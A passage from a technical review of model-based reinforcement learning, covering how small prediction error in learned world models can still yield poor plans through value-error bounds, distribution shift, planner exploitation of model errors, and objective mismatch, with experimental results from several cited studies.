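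Jiang's explanation is that theorists and practitioners measure one-step error differently. The usual bound requires a small total variation distance, which maximum likelihood training can achieve. The KL divergence is the expected amount by which the model's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of a perfect model, and by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.0002 therefore guarantees that at most 1% of the probability is misplaced. But according to Jiang, most deep reinforcement learning systems use a deterministic network trained to minimise squared error, and a small squared error does not guarantee a small total variation distance.

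Suppose the real cart moves to exactly 1.000 metres and the network predicts 1.001. Each distribution puts all its probability on one point, and the points differ, so the total variation distance is 1, just as it would be if the network were wrong by a kilometre. With δ = 1, even the tight bound allows a value error of 99 out of 100.

More data does not always make an exact prediction more likely. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies the same problem in programs that learn to copy an expert's actions. When a program learns a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with a slope of at most 1, from n exact examples at random points, its typical error can shrink as fast as 1/n, but the probability of missing the exact value stays at 1 for every n. Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but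 the rounding error can compound exponentially.

A network that predicts a Gaussian avoids the problem only if the real motion is random too. If the real cart lands on a single point, the distance is 1 whatever spread the network predicts. If the real position has a random spread of 1 centimetre and the model predicts the same spread with its centre a millimetre off, the distance falls to about 0.04. The tight bound still allows an error of 80 at that distance.

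Jiang finds some support for this explanation in the impossible images that Talvitie's models produced, since a model with a small total variation error would produce real images most of the time. The explanation is still a proposal, as Jiang says, and the note includes no experiments that test it against other explanations.

### How a smooth value function rescues squared error

Model-based planning does often work with networks trained on squared error, and the equation shows how it can. It contains the gap in next-state value, and total variation is only one way to limit that gap. Suppose that V̂ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most K for each unit of distance between two states. If the predicted next state is a distance ε from the real one, the gap is at most Kε, and the value error is at most

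γ/(1 − γ) × K × (average one-step error over the states visited)

The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, so a low squared error on those states now limits the value error.

In this formula, K includes the growth of errors over a rollout. If the starting state moves by one unit and each step under the policy multiplies a deviation by at most L, the deviation after k steps is at most Lᵏ. If the reward changes by at most R per unit of distance, the discounted reward at that step changes by at most R(γL)ᵏ. Summing over all steps gives K ≤ R/(1 − γL), provided γL is below 1. Asadi and colleagues prove this bound on K for optimal values as well, and derive the corresponding bound on the value error.

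Suppose the reward falls from 1 at a mark on the track to 0 a metre away, so that R is 1 per metre, and every prediction is a millimetre off. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.9, K is about 9.2 and the value error is at most 0.9 out of 100. With L = 1, K is 100 and the value error is at most 9.9. With L = 1.1, γL is above 1 and the argument gives no limit. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a similar bound directly in terms of prediction error, with an extra factor for how sharply the policy's actions change with the state.

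For random systems, the Wasserstein distance replaces ε, because the averages of V̂ under two distributions differ by at most K times the Wasserstein distance between them. Asadi and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a system that randomly moves each state up or down by a fixed amount, and a model that has the amount slightly wrong. If the real step is 10 centimetres and the model's is 10.1, the real and predicted next states from a given state never coincide. The total variation distance is therefore 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only a millimetre.

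Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, combine this with the factor of two. The loss from planning in the model is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times K times the Wasserstein error, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the model's optimal value function and the error is the largest over all states and actions. The bound holds even if the policy jumps from one action to another. Another of their bounds uses only the true optimal value function but has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so it is a hundred times weaker at γ = 0.99 if the two value functions are equally smooth.

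K can describe the smoothness of the learned model's values instead of the real system's. This is useful because an engineer can examine the model, or train it to have smooth values, but usually cannot check how smooth the real system's values are. Jiang remarks that properties of the learned model therefore deserve more attention than they have had.

Linear control is the clearest case in which a small model error leads to a small loss in planning. With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise of known size, minimising squared error is the same as maximum likelihood, and the value function is quadratic in the state, so it is smooth over any limited range. Zhou and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently accurate model in this setting yields a controller that stabilises the real system, with a loss proportional to the square of the model error.

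The distance between states helps predict value error only if nearby states have similar values. Asadi and colleagues tested this on 100,000 randomly generated systems, each with ten numbered states and paired with a random model. When each state's reward was its number, the model's Wasserstein error correlated closely with its value error. When rewards were random, and so unrelated between neighbouring states, Wasserstein distance predicted value error no better than total variation or KL divergence.

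### Cliff edges, contacts and long horizons

Suppose a rover drives along a cliff, and the value of its state is 100 on the path and 0 over the edge. The model predicts that the rover will stop half a millimetre inside the edge, but it stops half a millimetre outside. An error of one millimetre in position therefore produces an error of 100 in value. This value function has no finite Lipschitz constant K, so reducing the squared error doesn't guarantee a small value error unless the squared error reaches zero.

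Contacts produce the same kind of jump, as when the ball just clips the end of a wall. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that the Lipschitz constant may not exist where the reward or the dynamics jump, such as at grazing contacts, but reports that this has not been a substantial limitation in practice. The method explores a range of actions around the current one, and a finite slope can describe the change in value well enough over that range.

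Randomness can smooth out a jump. If the rover's stopping point has a random spread of 1 centimetre, both in reality and in the model, a millimetre's shift changes the chance of going over the edge by at most 4 percentage points, and the gap falls from 100 to 4. *Efficient Sampling in POMDPs with Lipschitz Bandits for Motion Planning* (2021) examines a similar effect in automated driving, where a yes-or-no collision penalty makes the value jump. Accurately computed values for several traffic scenarios showed that uncertainty about the vehicles only partly smoothed the jumps.

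Long horizons can also make the value function discontinuous. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) trains policies to reach a target safely and reports that a large discount factor can have this effect, which destabilises learning. In its drone-racing and highway experiments, a discount factor of γ = 0.95 was low enough to keep the value function Lipschitz continuous. With a much lower γ, a state from which the vehicle reaches the target late gets a value near zero and may look like a failure.

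When the pole is left to fall, a small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.37 per step, so keeping γL below 1 would require γ below 0.73, or an effective horizon of less than four steps. Under a policy that catches the pole, deviations shrink instead. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a smooth policy makes the real system stable in this sense, the values are Lipschitz and errors do not compound.

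They also show why we cannot assume such stability when the dynamics are unknown. They construct two linear systems, each stable both without a policy and with its own policy. Swapping the policies makes both systems unstable. If the model is the first system and reality is the second, the first policy's values in the model are smooth. But the average in the simulation lemma is over the states that the policy visits in the real system, and these move ever farther from the states on which the prediction error was measured.

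## Why plans lead to states where the model is wrong

A model can have a small average error on the recorded transitions but a large one on the transitions a plan goes through.

### Coverage and density ratios

Suppose that a model predicts 99% of the recorded transitions perfectly and has an error of 1 on the rest, so its average error is 0.01. If a plan spends half its steps on transitions of the badly predicted kind, its average error is 0.5. These transitions are 50 times as common in the plan as in the data, and the average error is 50 times as large. The factor of 50 is a density ratio: how often the plan visits a state and action, divided by how often they occur in the data. For any plan,

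average error under the plan ≤ largest density ratio × average error on the data

You et al. prove this for squared error in latent world models. They also show that the inequality does not limit the error once a plan reaches states that the data do not cover at all. The density ratio is infinite there, and a model can fit every recording perfectly while being wrong by any amount in those states.

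Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this means for lost return. In their analysis, an engineer collects data in some fixed way, fits a model and computes the policy π̂ with the lowest predicted cost. The true cost of π̂ then exceeds that of any other policy π′ by at most

½(c(π̂) + c(π′)) × γC/(1 − γ)² × ε

Here c is a policy's largest density ratio, C is the range of the cost per step, and ε is the model's average error on the data, measured as twice the total variation distance. With γ = 0.95 and C = 1, total costs lie between 0 and 20. If the model misplaces 0.05% of the probability on average, ε is 0.001. The loss is then at most 0.38 when both density ratios are 1, and at most 9.7 when c(π̂) is 50 and the other ratio is still 1.

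The dependence on c(π′) is unavoidable, since no method can be guaranteed to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. c(π̂) is a problem because the engineer has to collect the data before knowing which policy the planner will choose. Ross and Bagnell expect it to be large in practice. The model may greatly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and a planner that minimizes predicted cost will then choose policies that go there. The engineer can guard against this by sampling every state-action pair equally often, but the density ratio can still be as large as the number of pairs, which is 10,000 for 1,000 states and 10 actions. Such sampling also usually requires a simulator that can start from any state.

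### Predicted cost and true cost

You and colleagues state the problem in terms of the cost of a plan. They prove that the planner's loss is at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans the planner considers. This is the earlier argument about twice the worst value error, applied to action sequences.

The paper's summary of the theorem refers only to the gap between predicted and real cost for the plan that the planner chooses, but the planner's loss also depends on how far the model overestimates the cost of the truly best plan. Suppose the model correctly predicts a cost of 10 for one plan and wrongly predicts 11 for another that really costs 2. The planner picks the first plan and loses 8, even though the model predicted that plan's cost exactly.

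The inequality in You et al. includes this overestimate too, although they say that only underestimates matter. Underestimates are still the bigger danger, because a planner considers thousands of bad plans and a single large underestimate among them can mislead it.

Their experiments with trained models support the theory only weakly. Three models of the Push-T task that differed only in their random seed had validation losses between 0.0089 and 0.0103 and success rates from 78% to 92%. Across all their runs on two tasks, success had a rank correlation of 0.024 with validation loss and 0.62 with a score of how well the model predicted the states that the planner's candidates reach. But there were only three seeds per setting, and the Push-T models' losses were so similar that they could hardly have predicted success.

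Their artificial systems provide a cleaner test. The planner lost nothing when the system was linear or when the actions could not move the state away from the data. When neither was true, the average loss grew from 0.61 to 11.9 as the nonlinearity tripled. The theoretical limits rose from 20.5 to 564, so the theory predicted the direction of the change but greatly overestimated its size.

### Choosing the lowest prediction

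A planner can underestimate the cost of the plan it chooses even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose it scores N plans with the same true cost, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one with the most negative error. On average, this error is at most σ√(2 ln N) below zero. For the 300 candidates in one round of CEM, this bound is 3.4σ, and the actual average is about 2.9σ. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, and the bound for 3,000 is 4.0σ.

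*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted in the article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one, so the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

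When all the plans are equally good, this bias makes the prediction too optimistic but can't lead the planner to a worse plan. It becomes harmful when the model's errors are larger for worse plans. Suppose that 100 of the 300 candidates stay where data are plentiful. Each has a true cost of 1, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 200 go where data are scarce. Each has a true cost of 3, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost is typically about 0.75 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The planner therefore picks a plan from the second group about nine times in ten, and the true cost is 3 instead of 1.

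Errors matter less when true costs differ more. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, published in 2007, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart. If the candidates' true costs also follow a Gaussian, with standard deviation τ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any difference in predicted cost is real. This fraction is 90% when τ is three times σ, and 50% when τ equals σ.

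This is a problem for CEM because each round draws new candidates around the best ones from the previous round. The remaining plans become more alike in true cost, so unless the errors shrink as well, the planner's choices increasingly depend on model error. The √(2 ln N) formula doesn't cover this process, since it applies to candidates drawn without regard to earlier scores.

Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If every estimate is equally unreliable and has the same prior expected value, this corrects the optimism but leaves the ranking unchanged. Choosing better plans also requires information about which predictions are less reliable, which ensembles of models are meant to provide.

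### Exploiting a learned simulator

Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner or policy settles on actions because the model overestimates how well they will turn out. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports an early example from the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

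The team recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train a latent world model that also predicts whether the player has died. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary algorithm that favours the controllers with the highest predicted scores. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that nothing like this happens in the real game.

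Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data. Their controller also received the model's internal memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier for the controller to find movements that disrupted the simulation.

Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. The model outputs a probability distribution over next vectors, and a temperature setting controls how widely the samples vary. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and tested it in the real game:

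| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were no better than chance. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any policy would have got a near-perfect score in the simulation. The controller had nothing to learn there, so its failure in the real game is not a clear case of exploitation. At higher temperatures the monsters did fire, and a trick that relied on one exact response from the model would no longer have worked reliably. Too much randomness, however, made the simulated game too hard to learn from. The best temperature is uncertain, because scores at 1.15 had a standard deviation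 of 556 between games.

### Longer searches and worse plans

Most tests of latent world models report whether an episode with replanning succeeds, so they don't show what happens within a single search. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM once on each problem and executed its current plan after every iteration. They used three latent world models released by other teams: LeWorldModel, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a pretrained image encoder.

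DINO-WM was studied most closely on Wall, a task in which the agent must go through a door to reach a target in the next room. A plan consists of 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicts one state per block. The cross-entropy method (CEM) runs for 30 iterations with 300 candidate plans each, and the mean of its Gaussian after each iteration is the current plan.

On 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. Extending the search to 60 iterations lowered it to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. With LeWorldModel, the success rate fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on the two-room task. On all three tasks, the full search reduced the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

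Tian and colleagues also counted how often CEM found a successful plan and then replaced it with one that failed. On Wall, this happened on 64 of the 122 problems that CEM solved at some iteration (52%). In every case where they could compare the two plans, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so the error came from the model's ranking of the plans, not from CEM's search.

They call this percentage the adversarial rate, after adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a neural network give a wrong answer. They measured it for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, some with MPPI. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six, on at most 8%.

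The measure somewhat exaggerates the damage from searching longer. A problem counts as solved if any of the 30 plans solves it, so a planner whose plans barely succeed or barely fail will lose some problems by chance. On Cube, CEM lost 16% of the problems it had solved at some point, but its success rate was only four percentage points below its peak. On Wall, the success rate dropped by 17 points, which chance could not easily explain.

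To see how much the model's errors affected the choice of plan, the team executed 50 candidates from the same iteration on Wall. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. In the Gaussian example above, this would mean that true costs varied 2.4 times as much as the errors at iteration 10, and slightly less than the errors at iteration 20.

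The cause on Wall was a fault in DINO-WM's training data, which contain images and recorded positions. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned both, with a normal validation loss, and so predicted only half the true change in position for each action. The failing plans used actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original positions barely helped. Held-out data could not have revealed the fault, because their recorded positions had the same error.

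So the largest effects in the study are partly due to one faulty dataset. But the problem also occurred on Cube and on Reacher, where a simulated arm must reach a target. On Reacher, the final plan failed on 47% of the problems that CEM had solved.

### Trying to recognise the bad plans

An obvious remedy is to reject plans whose predicted states look unfamiliar. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. They measured how often each score would rank a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where 50% is no better than guessing:

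| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other tests for unfamiliar states | 56% | 63% |

These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted end is close to the goal, which is an ordinary image. For 95% of the failing plans on Cube, and all but one of those on Wall, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image. The rollout therefore appears to stay near the training data even when the real system does something else. Low density in the training data is a warning sign only if the planner can tell which states the real system will reach.

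The actions themselves gave slightly better clues on Wall, where many were larger than any in the training data. Scores based on their size reached at most 63%. Limiting all actions to the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on the two-room task. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been out of range, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

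### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' own remedy compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. They train a small network to do the reverse of what the transition model does: it takes two consecutive encoded states from the real data and infers what action led from one to the other. During planning, this network reads the actions back from the predicted states. If a plan contains a huge push but its predicted states show only a small movement, the actions read back will not match the planned ones. The planner adds a penalty for the mismatch:

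adjusted cost = predicted cost + β × (s_cost/s_r) × r

Here r is the average squared mismatch, and s_cost and s_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and of r among the current candidates. Their ratio puts the predicted cost and r on the same scale, so β alone sets the strength of the penalty. Tian and colleagues call this a round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

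The network predicts the sum of the five actions in a block, because the states at the two ends do not determine the individual actions. If an agent moves one unit per unit of action, the blocks (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) lead to the same place, and we can infer from the states only that the actions add up to 2. On the two-room task, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while one that predicted the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

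The penalty works if failing plans have a larger mismatch than good ones, by enough to outweigh their lower predicted cost. It doesn't have to identify every bad plan. In the seven combinations that lost the most problems, it raised the success of the final plan every time, although two of the gains were not statistically significant:

| Model and task | Planner | Solved problems later lost | Success alone | Success with the check |
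|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

On DINO-WM's Wall task, the check came close to the 82% that CEM reached after the team corrected the positions. It also did better there than stopping CEM at the best iteration (56%), tripling the number of candidates (45%) or penalising disagreement among five predictors (61%). The small gain on Reacher is unsurprising, because the actions there are torques on the arm's joints, and their effects do not simply add up within a block.

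When the planner already failed on few problems, the check did not significantly improve the success rate and sometimes lowered it. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, success fell from 67% to 52%. An engineer therefore has to execute some plans first to find out whether the planner needs the check. The check also can't detect a prediction that is wrong but consistent with the actions. If a model predicted that the agent would walk through a wall at its normal speed, the actions inferred from that prediction would match the planned ones.

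### Training on the planner's own trajectories

The round-trip check leaves the model unchanged. The alternative is to correct the model in the states its plans reach, which requires data from those states. Data as Demonstrator, described earlier, trains on the model's own predicted states but uses the original recordings as targets, so it provides no evidence about what happens in states outside those recordings.

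Ross and Bagnell's method collects data in rounds. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current model and gathers more transitions, half by running this policy on the real system and half from a fixed source of exploration data, such as an expert's demonstrations. It then refits the model to all the data collected so far. If the model wrongly predicts good outcomes in some states and the policy visits them, the next round's data include what really happened there.

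This removes c(π̂) from the bound. After enough rounds, the best policy found costs more than π′ by at most

c(π′) × γC/(1 − γ)² × ε

where ε is now the lowest average error that any model of the chosen type can achieve on the combined data. In the earlier example, with c(π′) = 1 and ε = 0.001, the limit returns to 0.38 regardless of where the planner's policies go. The fixed half of the data is necessary because the model might otherwise neglect the states that good policies visit. If it wrongly predicts a high cost there, the planner's own policies will stay away and never discover the mistake.

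The guarantee depends on some model of the chosen type fitting the combined data well. If none does, ε stays large and the policies may all be bad. It also requires the program to solve a new planning problem in every round and run each policy on the real system, including the early ones based on poor models.

Ross and Bagnell tested the iterative method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. The models were linear, and the tasks were to hover in strong random disturbances and to circle a point with the nose facing it. They compared the method with fitting a model only to exploration data. This data came from an expert controller, from the same controller with added noise, or from random variations around the desired flight path. The iterative method eventually performed well on every task with all three sources. When the model was fitted only to exploration data,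 the helicopter hovered well with just one of the three sources, whether or not the controls were delayed. A third method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off.

A linear predictor can make a bad plan look best even if its predicted cost has only one minimum, because that minimum can be in the wrong place. The helicopter results also count against You and colleagues' claim that a single minimum rules this out, since those models were linear and still led to poor policies.

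### Adversarial training

Agrawal and colleagues tried a similar approach, which they call online world modeling, on DINO-WM with gradient-based planning. This kind of planner follows the model's derivatives, so it can move straight towards action sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicts. The researchers ran the planner from the start of recorded trajectories, executed its plans in a simulator, and fine-tuned the model on the states the simulator reached.

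Adversarial training is an alternative that needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, the program calculates which small changes to the encoded state and the action would increase the prediction error most, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite those changes. This makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, which makes the predicted cost smoother. A different action would really lead to a slightly different state, so the training target is not strictly correct and the changes have to stay small. In the reported tests, the method worked with changes of up to one standard deviation in the actions and up to half a standard deviation in the encoded states.

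The results were much better for adversarial training. With a single plan from Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, the success rates were:

| Model | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM | 54% | 24% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on the planner's trajectories | 52% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 70% | 34% |

With replanning, the adversarially trained model scored 92% to 94% on the three tasks, compared with 68% to 80% for the original model. Fine-tuning on the planner's trajectories improved results only on PointMaze, from 68% to 88%.

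On Push-T, the original model was less accurate on planned trajectories than on recorded ones. Fine-tuning on the planner's trajectories removed this difference, but the plans succeeded no more often, which is surprising if the main problem is a lack of data where the plans go. Agrawal and colleagues had suggested a second cause of failure, that the predicted cost has many flat regions and poor local minima in which a gradient-based planner gets stuck. The results fit this explanation, and their plots of the predicted cost on Push-T show a smoother surface after adversarial training. The comparison between the two training methods isn't entirely even on Push-T, because adversarial training used 20,000 trajectories and fine-tuning on the planner's trajectories used 6,000. On Wall, both used the same 1,920, and adversarial training still did better.

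CEM does not use derivatives, so it should benefit less from a smoother cost. On PointMaze, adversarial training changed the success rate of a single CEM plan only slightly, from 90% to 88%. But on Push-T, adversarial training raised success from 78% to 94%, and fine-tuning on the gradient-based planner's trajectories raised it from 78% to 90%, so better predictions in the states that plans reach seem to have helped. On PointMaze, the same fine-tuning reduced CEM's success from 90% to 62%, perhaps because the gradient-based planner's trajectories did not cover the action sequences that CEM tries.

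## What the regression loss measures and what a decision needs

The fine-tuning results on Push-T suggest that an accurate model can produce bad plans for reasons other than missing data. The training loss averages over every number in the state and every transition in the data, so large and frequent errors count most. But a planner needs the model to predict correctly how the outcomes of alternative actions differ, and those differences can be small or rare.

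Suppose a robot has to catch a ball, and its model predicts images of 64 by 64 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The ball covers 4 bright pixels on a dark background, and moving leaves cover another 3,000. If the model gets each leaf pixel wrong by 0.05, the leaves add 3,000 × 0.05² = 7.5 to the squared error of the image. Leaving out the ball adds only 4. If the network has capacity for only one improvement, cutting the leaf error to 0.03 would reduce the loss by 4.8, more than learning to predict the ball would. Predicting the ball in the wrong place would add 8, so a model that can't place it reliably gets a lower loss by omitting it, even though the robot needs the ball's position to catch it.

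### The same error in different places

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) made inaccurate models by adding random noise to the true transitions of a test world. They held the total error fixed and changed only where it fell. In the test world, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal. Six of the state's twelve numbers describe the agent, the key and the door. The other six describe a colour, a switch that flips at every step and two drifting objects, none of which affects the task.

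A model with noise only in the six irrelevant numbers had an average squared error of 0.151 and reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as a perfect model. A model with most of its noise in the relevant numbers had nearly the same error, 0.152, but succeeded in only 37%. The planner doesn't use the irrelevant numbers, so errors in them could not have hurt it. The experiment shows that total error can be a very poor guide to planning success, but not how often this happens with ordinary models.

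Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. Noise in the model's colour lowered the success rate from 97% to 82%. Equally strong noise in the switch left it at 97%, although the model's total error was slightly higher.

The same team's learned models show the effect of rare events. One network was trained on 12,000 random transitions, few of which included picking up the key. When the agent picks up the key, the value for "carrying the key" should become 1, but the network predicted 0.19. In a rollout, the door opens only if this value is above 0.5, so the model predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. The mean squared error in this value over all transitions was only 0.07.

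Giving the relevant numbers more weight in the loss, the obvious fix, made planning worse here. The success rate was 75% with equal weights, 35% with more weight on the relevant numbers, and 4% when training ignored the irrelevant ones. Yet both reweighted models predicted the relevant numbers in the recorded behaviour more accurately than the equally weighted model did. Wang and colleagues attribute the 4% to rollouts that drifted away from the states in the training data. Across their seven types of learned model, neither the total error nor the error in the relevant numbers reliably ranked the models by planning success.

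### Likelihood and reward

Lambert and colleagues named objective mismatch and ran the first systematic tests of it. They used PETS, an algorithm that uses CEM to plan with probabilistic neural networks, and collected 1,000 trained models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model, they measured the log-likelihood on several datasets (higher is better) and compared it with the reward PETS earned using that model over ten trials.

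Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to yield more reward. This relationship weakened as the evaluation data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states and actions. Limited training coverage partly explains this, because the models were trained only on data from PETS's own attempts at the task.

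A second test avoids this problem. The team trained cart-pole models on data from the full range and ran the planner after every pass through the data. With probabilistic networks, the reward peaked and then declined, while the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore have meant stopping long after the reward peaked.

The third test was an attack on a single cart-pole model. Planning with the original model earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. An evolutionary search then altered only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the validation likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the altered model led to much the same planned actions as the original,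 except around step 25, where a small change in the predictions had a large effect on the plan. The attack shows that planning with a high-likelihood model can still give poor control, though it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models.

Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy, giving each transition a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from an expert trajectory. This helped the cart-pole planner when training data were scarce, but results were more variable with larger training sets. Training only on points very close to the expert trajectory also hurt performance, because the planner's random sampling takes the cart slightly off that path, where the model has no training data. The larger limitation is that the method requires the best trajectory in advance, and with that trajectory there would be little need for a planner. Weighting transitions by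 their reward doesn't require knowing the trajectory, but it would concentrate the model on states near the goal and neglect the states leading there.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that propose other solutions, most commonly training the model to preserve values instead of states.

### Errors that all the candidate plans share

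A planner compares plans that start from the same state, so it makes a difference whether the model errs in the same way on all of them. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the squared error on this basis. For K plans from one state, let pⱼ be the predicted encoding of plan j's outcome, zⱼ the encoding of its real outcome, and eⱼ = pⱼ − zⱼ the error. Let ē be the average error over the K plans. Each error is then ē plus a remainder eⱼ − ē, and its square is

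‖eⱼ‖² = ‖ē‖² + 2ē·(eⱼ − ē) + ‖eⱼ − ē‖²

The remainders add up to zero over the K plans, so the middle term vanishes in the average:

(1/K) Σ ‖eⱼ‖² = ‖ē‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖eⱼ − ē‖²

The first term on the right is the shared error and the second is the action-dependent error. Suppose that three pushes take a cart to 1, 2 and 3 metres, and the goal is at 3 metres. The encoding has two coordinates, the cart's position and the brightness of the room, and the cost of a plan is its squared distance from the goal in these coordinates. Three faulty models would give the following results:

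| Model's fault | Average squared error | Predicted costs | Push chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 2 too high for every push | 4, all shared | 8, 5, 4 | Third, which is correct |
| Position 2 metres too far for every push | 4, all shared | 0, 1, 4 | First, which stops 2 metres short |
| Same position, 2 metres, for every push | 0.67, all action-dependent | 1, 1, 1 | No preference |

The model with the smallest error is useless for choosing between the pushes. The first two models have equally large shared errors, but only one of them leads to a bad choice. In general, a shared error ē changes the difference in predicted cost between plans i and j by 2ē·(pᵢ − pⱼ), so it does no harm, however large, if it is at right angles to the differences between the predicted outcomes. The brightness error does no harm because the predicted outcomes of the three pushes differ only in position.

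Min and colleagues measured the shared and action-dependent parts of the error in four latent world models (DINO-WM, DreamerV3, PLDM and PreJEPA) on four tasks (Push-T, the two-room task, Reacher and Cube). For each task, they took 256 starting states and 300 plans per state from the last round of a CEM search with LeWorldModel, then ran every plan in a simulator. The shared error was larger than the action-dependent error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

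They then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the action-dependent part left more squared error than correcting only the shared part, but it gave better decisions, in that the predicted costs ranked the plans more accurately by their physical distance from the goal and the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost ended closer to it. Correcting only the shared part was not measurably better on either count in any of the 16 combinations.

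DINO-WM on Reacher is the most striking case. In a smaller preliminary sample, the shared part made up 92% of the squared error. Removing it raised the rank correlation between predicted cost and physical distance only from 0.63 to 0.64, while removing the other 8% raised it to 0.84.

These corrections can only diagnose errors, because they use outcomes that a planner doesn't have. They also supply different amounts of information. Correcting the shared part takes one average vector per starting state, while correcting the action-dependent part takes a separate vector for each of the 300 plans. The sizes of the two parts also depend on which plans are compared. With only four plans per state, from a different set of actions, the action-dependent part was larger in 15 of 16 combinations. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, which executed the average of the top 30 plans, correcting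 the shared part worked better on Push-T and Reacher. The size of an error component is therefore a poor guide to its importance, but neither component is always the one to fix.

### How squared error can shrink the effect of actions

Squared error can also encourage a model to understate what actions do. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between plans, relative to the true ones, and let c measure how well their directions agree, from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 for none. Min and colleagues show that the action-dependent error, as a fraction of the squared size of the true differences, is

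1 + g² − 2gc

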